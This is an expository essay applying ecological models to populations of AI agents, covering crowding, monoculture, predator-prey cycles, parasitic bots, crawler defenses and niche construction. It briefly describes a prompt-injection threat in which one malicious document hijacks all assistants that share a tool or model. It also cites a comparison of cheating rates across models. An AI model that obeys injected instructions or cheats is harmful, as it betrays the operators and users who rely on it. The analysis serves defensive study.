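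Johnson concludes that the ratio of places to agents determines whether sophistication helps. Seven cars with two charging stations should run identical cheap software, but with five stations they should have diverse models that learn. The comparison is uneven, though, because the level 1 results are calculated for agents that toss coins weighted to match the capacity, while the more sophisticated agents don't know the capacity or how many agents there are. With two places, each level 1 agent requests access two-sevenths of the time. A fairer baseline is seven agents that toss ordinary coins, and the binomial formula gives the overload for both weighted and ordinary coins.

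| Places | Weighted coins (level 1) | Ordinary coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Ordinary coins also do worse than level 1 when places are scarce and better when places are plentiful, and the change comes at the same point. With one place, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, slightly less often than ordinary coins would. Much of the crossover may therefore arise because about half the agents request access whatever the capacity. Johnson notes that level 5 demand stays around three or four even when there is room for more, so level 5 avoids some overload by leaving places empty.

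Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. With one place available, level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of rounds. But at least 91% of rounds were overloaded on average, so these agents must have won mostly by correctly staying away, which leaves a car uncharged.

Johnson relies on *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) to compare stronger and weaker models, since none of the five levels does so. In that study, four agents compete for two places. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, while agents deciding by coin toss would do so in 31%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how they added randomness. Personality alone had a large effect. When three agents shared one place,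 optimists overloaded it 89% of the time and cautious agents 25%.

### When acting alike helps

Ross and colleagues provide better evidence that capability matters. Across the 21 pairs among their seven models, more capable pairs made more similar trades, even after controlling for the asset's true value. Whether this similarity did harm depended on the information the models received. In a simulated market with accurate information, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. The researchers then showed every agent the same eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

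Even with accurate information, agents can crowd into the best option when it has limited room. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 AI shippers that each chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 wanted the same company. It ran out of trucks and raised its prices, and the shippers gradually spread out. This is density dependence acting through prices, and it can happen even if the shippers are identical.

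Splitting the shippers among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made no clear difference, since all three most often chose the same company on the first day. Buying from several vendors therefore doesn't guarantee diverse behavior. But showing each company's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, the value they got beyond what they paid.

### The Clone Game

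*The Clone Game*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concerns the danger of a **monoculture**, a population whose members share so much design that they act and fail alike. Unlike crowding, this danger may not show up in agents' results, because the agents can all perform well while remaining open to the same attack.

The usual test of a learner is regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always taking whichever single action turned out best. Suppose 1,000 assistants can open documents with either of two equally good tools, and they work together most easily if they all use the same one. If all choose tool A, none could do better by switching, so every agent's regret is zero. But a criminal who finds a document that hijacks tool A can hijack all 1,000. Regret doesn't measure this risk because the payoffs don't include the attack.

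*The Clone Game* proves that agents can achieve the highest possible total payoff and zero regret while all being vulnerable to the same attack. It measures this exposure by collision, which depends on how often agents take the same action. If a share xᵢ of agents takes action i, and an exploit works on only one action, then an exploit built for one randomly chosen agent works on another with probability Σxᵢ². This probability is 1 if all agents use tool A and 0.5 if they split evenly between two tools.

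The proposed remedy, Eco-MD, modifies Hedge, a standard learning method that makes an action more likely the higher its past rewards. Eco-MD adds a bonus for actions that are rare in the population, similar to the advantage of using a neglected resource in Avida. Each agent also has a private niche, which presumably helps keep learners from changing in step. The paper proves that if this pressure toward diversity fades over time, agents still learn with low regret, apart from an explicit added term.

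In six simple games, Eco-MD reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 47% and kept 94% of the payoff that Hedge earned. But its guarantee depends on the assumption that a different action stops the exploit. Two assistants that use different tools but share a language model may both follow the same malicious instruction, and a rarity bonus on their actions would not prevent that.

### What diversity costs

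Diversity has its own risks, especially if the extra kinds of agent are worse. Suppose the best available model has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach. A company could run all its agents on that model, or divide them equally among five models that each have an independent 6% chance.

| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of agents breached per year | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of at least one breach | 2% | 27% |
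| Chance that every agent is breached | 2% | less than one in a million |

The single model is better if damage grows in proportion to the number of agents breached, but five models are better if losing all the agents at once would be catastrophic, as it might be for a hospital or a power grid. The same trade-off applies to conduct. By Gray Swan's figures, a company that moved half its agents from GPT-6.2 Astra to Grok 4.7 to diversify would raise its average cheating rate from under 1% to about 26%.

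Testing also becomes harder with more kinds of agent. Five kinds form ten pairs that might interact badly, and a change to one kind means rechecking four of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar point about hiring. When every firm uses the same algorithm, investigators can trace discrimination to it and correct it once, whereas the combined effect of many algorithms is hard to untangle. They also reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not firms share an algorithm, although they may be different people.

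Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms together can use more information than one, provided that each is about as good as the single algorithm. But they point out that one system could combine all their judgments and do at least as well, if combining them is practical. This answers the objection about information, but crowding remains if the combined system gives everyone the same recommendation.

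Varying when agents act is often an easier way to fix crowding than varying their design. Early Ethernet networks did this with identical hardware. When two computers transmitted at once, each waited a random time before trying again. Agents with the same model could take numbered turns, so that 60 of the 100 use the server in each round and the rest go first in the next. The operator then has only one design to test, but the same attack could still work on every agent.

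## Predators, prey and parasites among programs

Crowded agents harm one another because they need the same resources. Other agents gain by taking resources that another agent already has. A **predator** does this by putting another agent, its **prey**, out of action. For example, a bot might drain a trading agent's account until the operator shuts the trading agent down. A **parasite** takes some of the resources of another agent, its **host**, and usually leaves it running. For example, a program might trick a company's coding agent into using part of its computing allowance on a stranger's work.

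These definitions depend on effects, so a predator need not be malicious. If a security agent earns its operator a bounty for each scam bot it shuts down, and the operator spends the money on more security agents, those agents are predators and the scam bots are their prey. A spam filter that runs whether or not there is any spam is not a predator, because catching more spam doesn't produce more filters.

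### The predator-prey equations

Lotka in 1925 and Volterra in 1926 worked out what happens when one population lives off another. With N prey and P predators, their equations are

dN/dt = aN − bNP

dP/dt = d × NP − cP

Here a is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, and b is how much each predator lowers it. Without prey, predators disappear at rate c, and each prey agent raises the predators' growth rate by d.

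With a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.01 per month, ten bounty hunters (P = a/b) are just enough to stop the scam bots from multiplying, and 50 scam bots (N = c/d) bring in just enough bounties to keep the number of hunters steady. Both populations therefore stay constant at these numbers. At any other numbers, they cycle through four phases.

| Scam bots | Hunters | Growth per scam bot | Growth per hunter |
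|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 80 | 14 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| 30 | 14 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 30 | 6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

At first, scam bots are plentiful and hunters are few, so both populations grow. Once there are more than ten hunters, the scam bots decline, but the hunters keep multiplying as long as more than 50 scam bots remain. Below that number, bounties are too scarce and the hunters decline too. When fewer than ten hunters are left, the scam bots recover and the cycle starts again. Small cycles last 2π/√(ac), or about 8.9 months, and the hunters peak a quarter of a cycle after the scam bots.

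### Why the basic model is fragile

In these equations, the quantity dN − c ln N + bP − a ln P never changes, so the starting numbers determine the size of the swings. If there are 50 scam bots and five hunters at the start, the number of scam bots swings between 18 and 108. With only one hunter at the start, it swings between 1 and 276. Any disturbance moves the populations to a different cycle, where they stay until the next disturbance. Lecture notes from West Virginia University call such cycles neutrally stable. Real populations consist of whole individuals, so a population that falls to a single agent may well die out by chance.

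The model also assumes that prey never run short of food and that predators never get full. According to NIMBioS's *Predator-Prey Dynamics*, models without these assumptions generally fit observed cycles better. Dropping either assumption changes the outcome. For example, if the environment can sustain only 200 scam bots, the term aN becomes aN(1 − N/200), and the swings halve about every five and a half months until both populations are steady.

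A limit on how fast each hunter can catch prey has the opposite effect. If each catch keeps a hunter busy for a tenth of a month, the balance point moves to 100 scam bots. It is stable only if the environment could sustain fewer than 300 of them. If the environment could sustain more, both populations settle into a lasting cycle and return to it after a disturbance. The ecologist Michael Rosenzweig described this effect in 1971 and called it the paradox of enrichment, because giving the prey more food can endanger both species. For agents, the extra food could be cheaper computing power.

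### The Volterra principle

Volterra wanted to explain why predators made up a larger share of the fish caught in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was much less fishing. Fishing removes predators and prey alike. Suppose that something removes both scam bots and hunters at a rate h. The scam bots' growth rate falls from a to a − h, and the hunters' loss rate rises from c to c + h, so the balance point becomes

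N = (c + h)/d and P = (a − h)/b.

With h = 0.2, this gives 70 scam bots and 8 hunters, compared with 50 and 10 before. These are also the averages over a full cycle. Removing both kinds therefore leaves more prey, as long as h is less than a. If h is greater than a, the prey die out and the predators follow.

In the 1940s, citrus growers who had relied on ladybugs to control scale insects switched to the insecticide DDT, which killed both, according to lecture notes from San Diego State University. The scale insects then became more numerous.

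An indiscriminate shutdown of AI agents could have the same result. If a platform suspends accounts for looking automated, it removes security agents along with scam bots. In the model, the loss of the hunters causes the entire increase in scam bots. Removing only hunters at a rate of 0.2 also raises the number of scam bots to 70. Removing only scam bots leaves their average at 50, because the hunters then have less to live on and decline to 8.

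Brief shutdowns can be worse. If a platform removes 90% of both populations once, 5 scam bots and 1 hunter remain. The scam bots multiply almost unchecked and reach about 360 before the hunters catch up. A real population would probably run out of victims before reaching that number, but scam bots recover before hunters, which is a good reason to restart defensive agents first.

Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, looked for this result in several models, because a prediction that many models share is less likely to come from one model's simplifications. It holds, for example, in the version with room for 200 scam bots, where removal at rate 0.2 raises their number from 50 to 70 and cuts the hunters from 7.5 to 4.5. But Räz, in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, argues that the models are cases of one general model. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence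 than it seems, because they may share the assumption that produces the result.

One such assumption is that predators live off their prey, but many defensive agents don't. If a company pays for a fixed number of hunters and each slows the scam bots by 0.1, a shutdown at rate 0.2 slows the bots as much as two hunters would. The shutdown then backfires only if it removes more than two of the company's hunters. Anyone planning a mass shutdown should find out how many defensive agents it would remove and whether anyone would replace them.

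### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra's programs could run one another's code, which made parasites possible. The first ones arose from errors as small as a single changed bit, which could make an 80-instruction program mistake a marker in its middle for its end. The program then produced 45-instruction offspring that lacked the copying routine. These parasites could reproduce only if they found another program's copying routine within a few hundred instructions of their own position. They did their hosts no direct harm but competed with them for space, and they had an advantage because they had less to copy.

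When parasites became common, hosts became scarce and most parasites could no longer find a copying routine. Each failed search counted as an error and moved the parasite up the reaper's queue. As the parasites died, the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in the cycles Lotka and Volterra had predicted.

With mutation switched on, the programs changed too. Ray illustrates one race between hosts and parasites with a series of images of the memory. Parasites spread until ordinary hosts are rare, then a few immune hosts appear. The immune hosts multiply and confine the parasites to one part of the memory, where they are close to extinction. In other runs, parasites 51 instructions long evolved a way around the immunity.

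Some hosts in turn exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these "hyper-parasites", the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants came to depend on similar neighbors to reproduce. Then programs of only 27 instructions evolved and exploited this cooperation by seizing control as it passed between neighbors.

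Parasites also preserved variety, as Hutchinson thought predators could do among plankton. When 20 sizes of host competed without parasites, only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. With the 45-instruction parasite added to the same community, 16 sizes remained after the same period, counting the parasite. This was a single comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

Parasites can also destroy the whole community. *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites* (Spirov, 2023) reviews work with Stringmol, a system in which programs copy other programs rather than themselves. In early experiments, shorter programs that were copied but copied nothing themselves soon drove everything to extinction. When researchers spread the programs out in space, some communities lasted long enough to form moving waves of hosts and parasites, and the hosts evolved ways to tell copies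 of themselves from parasites. Separation helps because parasites that kill off their local hosts die with them, while hosts elsewhere survive. Keeping groups of AI agents apart could protect them in a similar way, though it would also block useful exchanges.

### The Red Queen

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running one can do to stay in the same place. Biologists use the name "Red Queen" for evolution in which each side must keep changing because its enemies do. *Running with the Red Queen* distinguishes several forms, including arms races, fluctuating dynamics and chases. In an arms race, both sides develop more and more of a trait, such as speed. The race can end when the two sides reach a balance or one dies out. In fluctuating dynamics, parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common, so rare types have an advantage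 until they become common themselves.

These are changes in traits, whereas the predator-prey cycle is a change in numbers. Either can occur without the other, but they do affect each other. *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen* argues that swings in population size, and the chance they introduce, dramatically alter how hosts and parasites evolve. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns that fluctuating dynamics can look like steady escalation until the direction reverses. Two years of data on bots and defenses may therefore be too short a record to distinguish an arms race from a slow alternation between old tactics.

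### How parasites made Avida's organisms more complex

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues studied a contest between hosts and parasites in Avida in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). Hosts obtained resources by performing any of nine logic tasks, and harder tasks brought no more resources than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one task, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. All hosts started with NOT, the simplest task.

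EQU, the hardest task, evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. In the earlier experiment by Lenski and colleagues, EQU evolved only where simpler tasks also earned rewards that grew with difficulty. Parasites evidently had some of the same effect as those rewards.

Zaman and colleagues concluded that an arms race was not enough to explain why hosts evolved to perform harder tasks. Performing a harder task doesn't protect a host from parasites that perform the same one, and hosts could in principle have switched back and forth between two easy tasks. They didn't because individual parasites often performed four or five tasks, including some that current hosts had abandoned, so a host that returned to an old task was still in danger. Hosts escaped by evolving tasks that few parasites could perform, and those tended to be hard.

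The researchers tested this explanation by removing the memory. They let hosts and parasites take turns adapting but kept only a single mutant at each step, so there was little selection for parasites to retain old abilities. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In another version, the hosts faced a diverse set of parasites frozen halfway through a run. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond, so both the stock of old attacks and the parasites' continuing response contributed to host complexity.

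The first result is more practical for deployed agents, because storing an old attack takes almost no resources, so a defender can't assume that a loophole is safe to reopen just because nobody has used it recently. It is less certain that attackers would make AI agents more complex, because a developer can often close a loophole with a simple rule, which the hosts in Avida could not do.

Hosts can also protect themselves by becoming harder to predict. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019), hosts gain resources by predicting a string of ones and zeros, and parasites gain them by predicting their hosts. Hosts can make some of their choices at random, but they then predict their environment less well. If parasites gain 0.4 units per correct guess, they die out even without this defense. At 0.5 units, moderate randomness eliminates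 them, and hosts benefit more from losing their parasites than they lose by predicting less well. At 0.7 units, parasites survive even on completely random hosts, so randomness only leaves hosts worse off. Trading agents face a similar choice, since a bot that can predict their orders can profit from them.

### Cycles in simulations of learning agents

The programs in Tierra and Avida adapt only by mutation. Several studies have instead used simulated animals controlled by neural networks, most of which learn from experience. The best known, *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), put 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of a million squares. A predator starved after about 100 steps without food, and several predators had to cooperate to catch one prey. The predators learned to hunt through reinforcement learning,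 which strengthens behavior that leads to rewards.

Both populations rose and fell in fairly regular cycles. Yang and colleagues fitted the predator-prey equations to two runs, in which the prey had birth rates of 0.006 and 0.01 per step. The fitted constants imply a balance of about 1,600 prey and 17,900 predators in the first run, and 1,300 prey and 24,100 predators in the second. Faster-breeding prey led to more predators but no more prey, as the equations predict, because the prey's growth rate affects only the predators' balance point.

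The study supports less than its title suggests. The researchers used the run with two million agents to test whether predators hunted in groups, and they kept the number of predators fixed, so the run couldn't show a population cycle. They also say that predators lag behind prey by a quarter of a cycle, but that one population peaks when the other is lowest, which would be a lag of half a cycle.

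Yang and colleagues switched off learning in predators that had trained with slow-breeding prey and then had to hunt fast-breeding ones. The predators starved and the prey multiplied without limit. The researchers conclude that learning is essential, but the test shows only that these predators needed it to adjust to a new environment.

In *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem*, Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020) let the prey learn too. Animals that moved at random produced irregular cycles, with prey close to zero for long periods, so cycles can occur without learning. Trained animals produced regular cycles, with peaks of about 1,200 predators and 800 prey. But another set of trained animals cycled for only 10,000 steps before settling into a steady balance. Similar rules can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on what the animals happen to learn.

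In a separate version of the model, the predators' attack strength and the prey's resistance could evolve. After 200,000 steps, they had risen to about 5 and 5.5 respectively in animals that had learned, compared with about 3.5 for both in animals that moved at random. Learning sped up this arms race, probably because skilled hunters and skilled prey put each other under more pressure. However, higher values of either trait apparently had no penalty in the model, so little stopped them from rising.

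Researchers designed the predators in these studies as predators, but in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), agents could kill but didn't have to. Populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network, lived on maps of up to a million squares. They received no rewards and changed only through mutation and selection. An agent could attack another in front of it and then eat the resources its victim dropped.

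Agents that could see attacked fairly rarely, but about 75% of their attacks killed. Bejjani and colleagues take this as a sign of specialized predation, but they note that blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they gathered in dense clusters where an attack was unlikely to miss. The kill rate also doesn't show whether attackers ate what their victims dropped, and killing a neighbor could benefit the attacker just by removing a competitor. Since any agent could attack any other, there were no separate populations of predators and prey whose numbers could cycle against each other. Populations that could see were larger and steadier than blind ones.

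*Tuning Agent-Based Predator-Prey Models Toward Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (Mandl, Chaturvedi and van Gerven, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that predator and prey populations do not cycle automatically. Its simulated wolves and sheep had neural networks, some random and some evolved to find food. The populations showed no sustained cycles when settings such as the energy in grass and the energy needed to reproduce were chosen at random. An algorithm then adjusted 12 of these settings, trying 16 combinations in each of 150 rounds. It scored each combination on whether both populations kept rising and falling, with the wolves lagging behind the sheep and neither dying out. Lasting cycles appeared only after this tuning.

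The wolves had already learned to gather where sheep were common, but this evolved behavior was not enough to produce the cycles. Mandl and colleagues state that their model does not discover the cycles on its own. They did not measure what share of all possible settings would produce cycles, so we can't estimate how likely cycles are elsewhere. But nobody tunes a market or a website to keep bots and their victims in balance, so a forecaster should not assume a cycle merely because one kind of agent lives off another.

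### Bots that exploit other bots' trades

Cryptocurrency exchanges offer some of the best evidence of parasitism among deployed programs. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, a trade is often visible to everyone before it takes effect, and whoever assembles the next block of transactions decides their order. This makes sandwich attacks possible, in which a bot spots a large pending purchase, buys first, lets the victim's purchase push up the price, and sells immediately afterward.

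An exchange that holds $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 tokens might set its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A trader who spends $50,000 there should receive 47,619 tokens. If a bot spends $50,000 first, the trader gets only 43,290. The bot then sells its 47,619 tokens for about $54,750, a profit of about $4,750 before fees. The trader can prevent this by setting a minimum number of tokens to accept, but if the minimum is too high, ordinary price changes will cancel the trade.

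"Flash Boys 2.0" (Daian et al., 2019) describes how trading bots bid against one another for the best place in line, raising their offers within seconds. Many traders have since begun sending orders through private channels where bots can't see them. Others have attacked the bots. In 2021 a programmer released Salmonella, a token that reported a normal transfer but delivered only a tenth of the amount to anyone except its owner. Bots that tried to sandwich trades in it, by buying just before another trader and selling just after, were left with little to sell. A bot can avoid the trap by checking in advance how much it would actually receive.

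A larger counterattack came in April 2023. According to US prosecutors, two brothers used bait trades and a software flaw to take about $25 million from sandwich bots in roughly 12 seconds. Their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. The attack worked much like Tierra's hyper-parasites, because it turned the bots' own method of making money against them.

Sandwich bots on Ethereum took nearly $10 million a month in late 2024 but only about $2.5 million in October 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm EigenPhi that Cointelegraph published in late 2025. Trading on the exchanges grew over the same period. In the predator-prey equations, predators decline after their prey become scarce. Here the supply of possible victims increased, so better defenses or competition among the bots are more plausible explanations than a predator-prey cycle.

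### Crawlers and website defenses

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages, and many now do so to train AI models or to answer users' questions. They resemble grazing animals more than predators, because copying a page doesn't destroy it, but every request uses some of the site's computing power. The site may get no reader in return.

Most sites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but crawlers can ignore it. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that AI bots ignored the file in 3.3% of requests in late 2024 and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Sites responded with stronger defenses. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which wastes the time of crawlers that ignore robots.txt by leading them into a maze of machine-written pages. Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion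 requests a day from AI crawlers on its network, just under 1% of all requests.

Another defense, Anubis, makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it shows a page. The delay is minor for a person but adds up for a crawler requesting millions of pages. When the software project GNOME installed it, only 3% of 81,000 requests got through in two and a half hours. In August 2025, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers had become able to solve the puzzles. That month, Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as ordinary browsers when sites blocked them, which Perplexity disputed.

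This sequence of defense and counter-defense within a few months is good evidence of an arms race. The numbers call for some caution because TollBit and Cloudflare both sell protection against bots. The numbers also measure requests rather than crawlers, and one crawler can send a million requests, so a rise in traffic doesn't show that the crawler population has grown.

### Opposing bots on Wikipedia

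"Even Good Bots Fight" (2017), by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, examined ten years of edits by Wikipedia's bots, which do routine work such as fixing links and removing vandalism. On the English edition, the average bot undid other bots' edits 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor undid other people's edits about three times. The paper took this as evidence that simple bots designed to be helpful can get into long conflicts.

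R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied the same kind of data later that year and disagreed. They read the edits and the discussions around them, and found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. For example, if editors renamed a page twice, bots would correct the links each time, and the second correction would count as undoing the first. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why the bots made these edits, which a count of reversals cannot do.

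Even a real fight between these bots would not be predation. A bot that undoes another bot's edit gains no computing power or money, and nobody runs more copies of it as a result. Many of the reversals involved links between language editions, and in 2013 Wikipedia moved those links to Wikidata, a central database. The bots that had maintained the links were no longer needed because people had removed the task, not because other bots had displaced them.

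### Why arms races are easier to find than cycles

None of this evidence from deployed programs shows a population cycle. The blockchain bots and the crawlers are in arms races, and the Wikipedia bots were mostly not in conflict. The known cycles come from Tierra with mutation switched off and from simulations, some of which researchers adjusted to produce cycles.

Missing data may be part of the reason. To recognize a cycle, an analyst would need counts of both populations over several rises and falls, showing that the exploiters' peaks regularly follow their victims' peaks. Operators of malicious bots don't publish such counts, and most available figures measure requests, attacks or profits instead.

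But cycles may be less common among programs than among animals. Lynx starve when there are no hares, whereas an operator can easily switch off a bot and restart it when victims return, so the number of running bots need not lag far behind the number of victims. Many bots can also switch to other victims. If one site blocks a crawler, it can go to another, and a sandwich bot can monitor thousands of tokens, so a shortage of one kind of victim hardly affects it.

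The cycle in the scam-bot example takes almost nine months, and its length depends on a and c staying constant. The crawlers visiting Codeberg got past a new defense within months, and a developer can release a patch in a day. Each change alters b or d, which describe how easily predators catch prey and how much they gain from it, so the balance point moves before the populations complete one cycle around it. Cycles are most likely where exploiters depend on a single kind of victim, multiply by reinvesting what they take, and face defenses that rarely change.

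## Agents that alter the environment others depend on

Agents leave things behind, such as notes, code, tools and web pages, which can help or hinder other agents that start long after the agents that made them have stopped. Similarly, a beaver dam can outlast the beavers that built it, and earthworms change the soil for plants that grow there later. By contrast, a bot that preys on another, or competes with it for a job, affects it only while both are running.

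Biologists call this **niche construction**. In a 2003 book, John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman defined it as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. They used "niche" to mean all the selection pressures on a population, which differs slightly from the conditions and resources that matter in models of competition.

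Taken literally, the definition of niche construction covers almost everything an organism does, including warming the air around its body. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) gives a more practical test. An organism has to change its environment significantly, and the change has to alter the selection pressures on some population, which may belong to another species. To show that niche construction has also affected evolution, researchers need evidence that this population changed in response.

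An AI agent that adds a tool to a shared code repository makes a lasting change to its environment. The change counts as niche construction if agents that can use the tool then do better than agents that can't. Loading a web page doesn't count, because it only uses a little of the server's capacity for a moment. Niche construction doesn't have to be intentional. For example, some snails in the Negev desert eat lichens that grow inside rocks, and the soil they produce as a byproduct supports an ecosystem.

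### Does the idea add anything?

Biologists agree that niche construction happens but disagree on whether it requires a change in evolutionary theory. The 2003 book called it "a second major participant in evolution" after natural selection, one of several statements that *Niche Markets* (Manning and Godfray, 2004) described as bold. Laland and four skeptics later wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) to set out exactly where they disagreed.

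One of their examples is the ability to digest milk. All babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can, and those adults are most common in populations with a long history of dairy farming. The skeptics argued that farming changed what people ate, and natural selection then favored genes for digesting milk. They compared farming to a change in climate, which can also cause selection but isn't called an evolutionary process. Laland replied that the climate doesn't depend on the population it affects, whereas the spread of farming and the spread of the genes influenced each other. He also credited researchers sympathetic to his view with showing that farming came before the genetic change, when others had long assumed the reverse. The skeptics answered that standard theory explains the corrected history just as well. They wanted a prediction that standard theory could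 not explain, and did not think there was one.

The skeptics' theoretical case seems stronger, but a forecaster of agent populations doesn't need to take sides, because both sides would include the altered environment as a variable in a model. The skeptics also point out that organisms can damage their environment as well as improve it, so what agents leave behind may not be useful to later ones.

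### A model with a stock

The simplest model follows a stock of something as well as a population. Suppose that a company's coding agents share a collection of notes. Let E be the number of useful notes and N the number of agents. Each agent adds a notes a week, and a fraction δ of the notes goes out of date, so that

E next week = (1 − δ)E + aN.

The company starts more agents when they work well and shuts some down when they don't, so growth depends on the notes:

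growth per agent = bE − c.

Here c is the weekly rate of loss without notes, and b is how much each note raises the growth rate. Writing notes and benefiting from them are separate in this model. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* makes the same separation for living things, with one trait that creates a resource and another that responds to it.

If the agents stop writing, (1 − δ)ᵗ of the stock remains after t weeks. With 10% decay a week, half the notes are still useful after about six and a half weeks and 35% after ten, even if every agent that wrote them is gone.

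Building up the stock is just as slow. If the company runs 100 agents and each adds one note a week, the stock approaches aN/δ, or 1,000 notes. With b = 0.0001 and c = 0.05, the agents need 500 notes to break even.

| Weeks of writing | Useful notes | Growth per agent, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.0% |
| 5 | 410 | −0.9% |
| 10 | 651 | +1.5% |
| 20 | 878 | +3.8% |
| 40 | 985 | +4.9% |

The last column shows how fast the population would change if the company stopped holding it at 100. A manager who judged the project after five weeks would probably cancel it, although it would have passed the break-even point two weeks later.

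The same delay creates momentum once the stock is full. If an update makes the agents stop writing notes, and the company now lets their number vary, the population keeps growing for seven weeks, from 100 to about 118, before it starts to shrink. Anyone who checked the population a month after the update would conclude that the update had done no harm.

A stock of notes can also make the kind of agent that built it hard to displace. Suppose a new kind gets 20% more benefit from each note but can't read the old kind's notes. If each kind had 1,000 notes, the new kind would grow by 7% a week and the old kind by 5%. But the new kind starts with no notes, so it shrinks by 5% a week while the old kind grows. Its developer would have to keep 100 of the new agents running for about five weeks, at a loss, before they broke even, and for 17 weeks before they grew as fast as the old ones. If notes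 lost only 1% of their value a week, the old kind could accumulate ten times as many and would be even harder to displace.

Laland and colleagues report that genetic models of niche construction produce similar time lags, momentum and inertia, and sometimes sudden collapses or cycles. In some of these models, a gene that would otherwise be harmful spreads to the whole population.

### Selection without reproduction

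Many AI agents run for a few hours and leave no successors, so they seem to fail Lewontin's condition of inheritance. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) argue that traces in the environment can take the place of inheritance. Their theory replaces heredity, which links parents to offspring, with what they call memory. A population has memory if its mix of types stays fairly stable over time, whatever the cause.

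They tested this in a simulation with two types of unit, A and B, which could stand for two kinds of molecule. The environment produces both types at random, each at its own baseline rate. A unit never makes another unit, but it can leave a lasting effect that makes the environment produce more of its type in that place. At regular intervals an extinction removes every unit and leaves only these effects.

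In one set of runs, the environment at first produced B twice as fast as A, but only A left traces. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B also left traces, half as strong as A's, B was more common at first and A took longer to overtake it. With limited resources, A needed more than a dozen extinctions to reach a comparable share.

Papale and colleagues then gave B a different advantage by letting each B unit last 20 time steps and each A unit only 10. B dominated when neither type left traces, and A dominated when only A left them. When both left traces and A's were twice as strong as B's, the two types ended up about equally common, so leaving traces helps a type but doesn't guarantee dominance.

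The last experiment used a 10-by-10 grid of separate places, 99 of which produced no A units at the start. During each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighboring place instead of disappearing. A unit that moved also left its trace in the new place. B still lasted longer, but A was the more common type across the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost replaced B after 35.

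The simulation proves that selection can work this way, but not that it does so in any particular system. It also has no mutation, so it can show one existing type displacing another but not a new ability evolving. Papale and colleagues left the effect of fading traces to future work. That effect matters a great deal for AI agents, because notes go out of date and operators delete files.

A simple extension shows how much. Suppose that each trace adds k units to production per time step and that a fraction δ of the traces fades. An average trace then leads to m = k/δ further units before it is gone. Each of those leads to m more, and so on, so if m is less than 1, production settles at

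baseline rate / (1 − m).

If A starts at half of B's rate and only A leaves traces, A catches up when m is 0.5. If the traces fade twice as fast, m falls to 0.25 and A's rate never exceeds two-thirds of B's. A type that starts at a disadvantage can therefore win because of the traces it leaves, but only if they last long enough.

### Do AI agents fit the model?

Biologists use the term "ecological inheritance" when organisms receive an environment that earlier generations have altered. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) argues that this can happen wherever agents read from and write to a shared medium, whatever the agents are made of. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how strong the effect is in any real system.

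*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents that run on language models can leave objects that work like notes or signposts, and other agents can read, edit, move or destroy them. Some agents left markers that others later used to find their way and gather food. Since the objects outlast the agents that made them, later agents can revise earlier rules and conventions instead of starting again.

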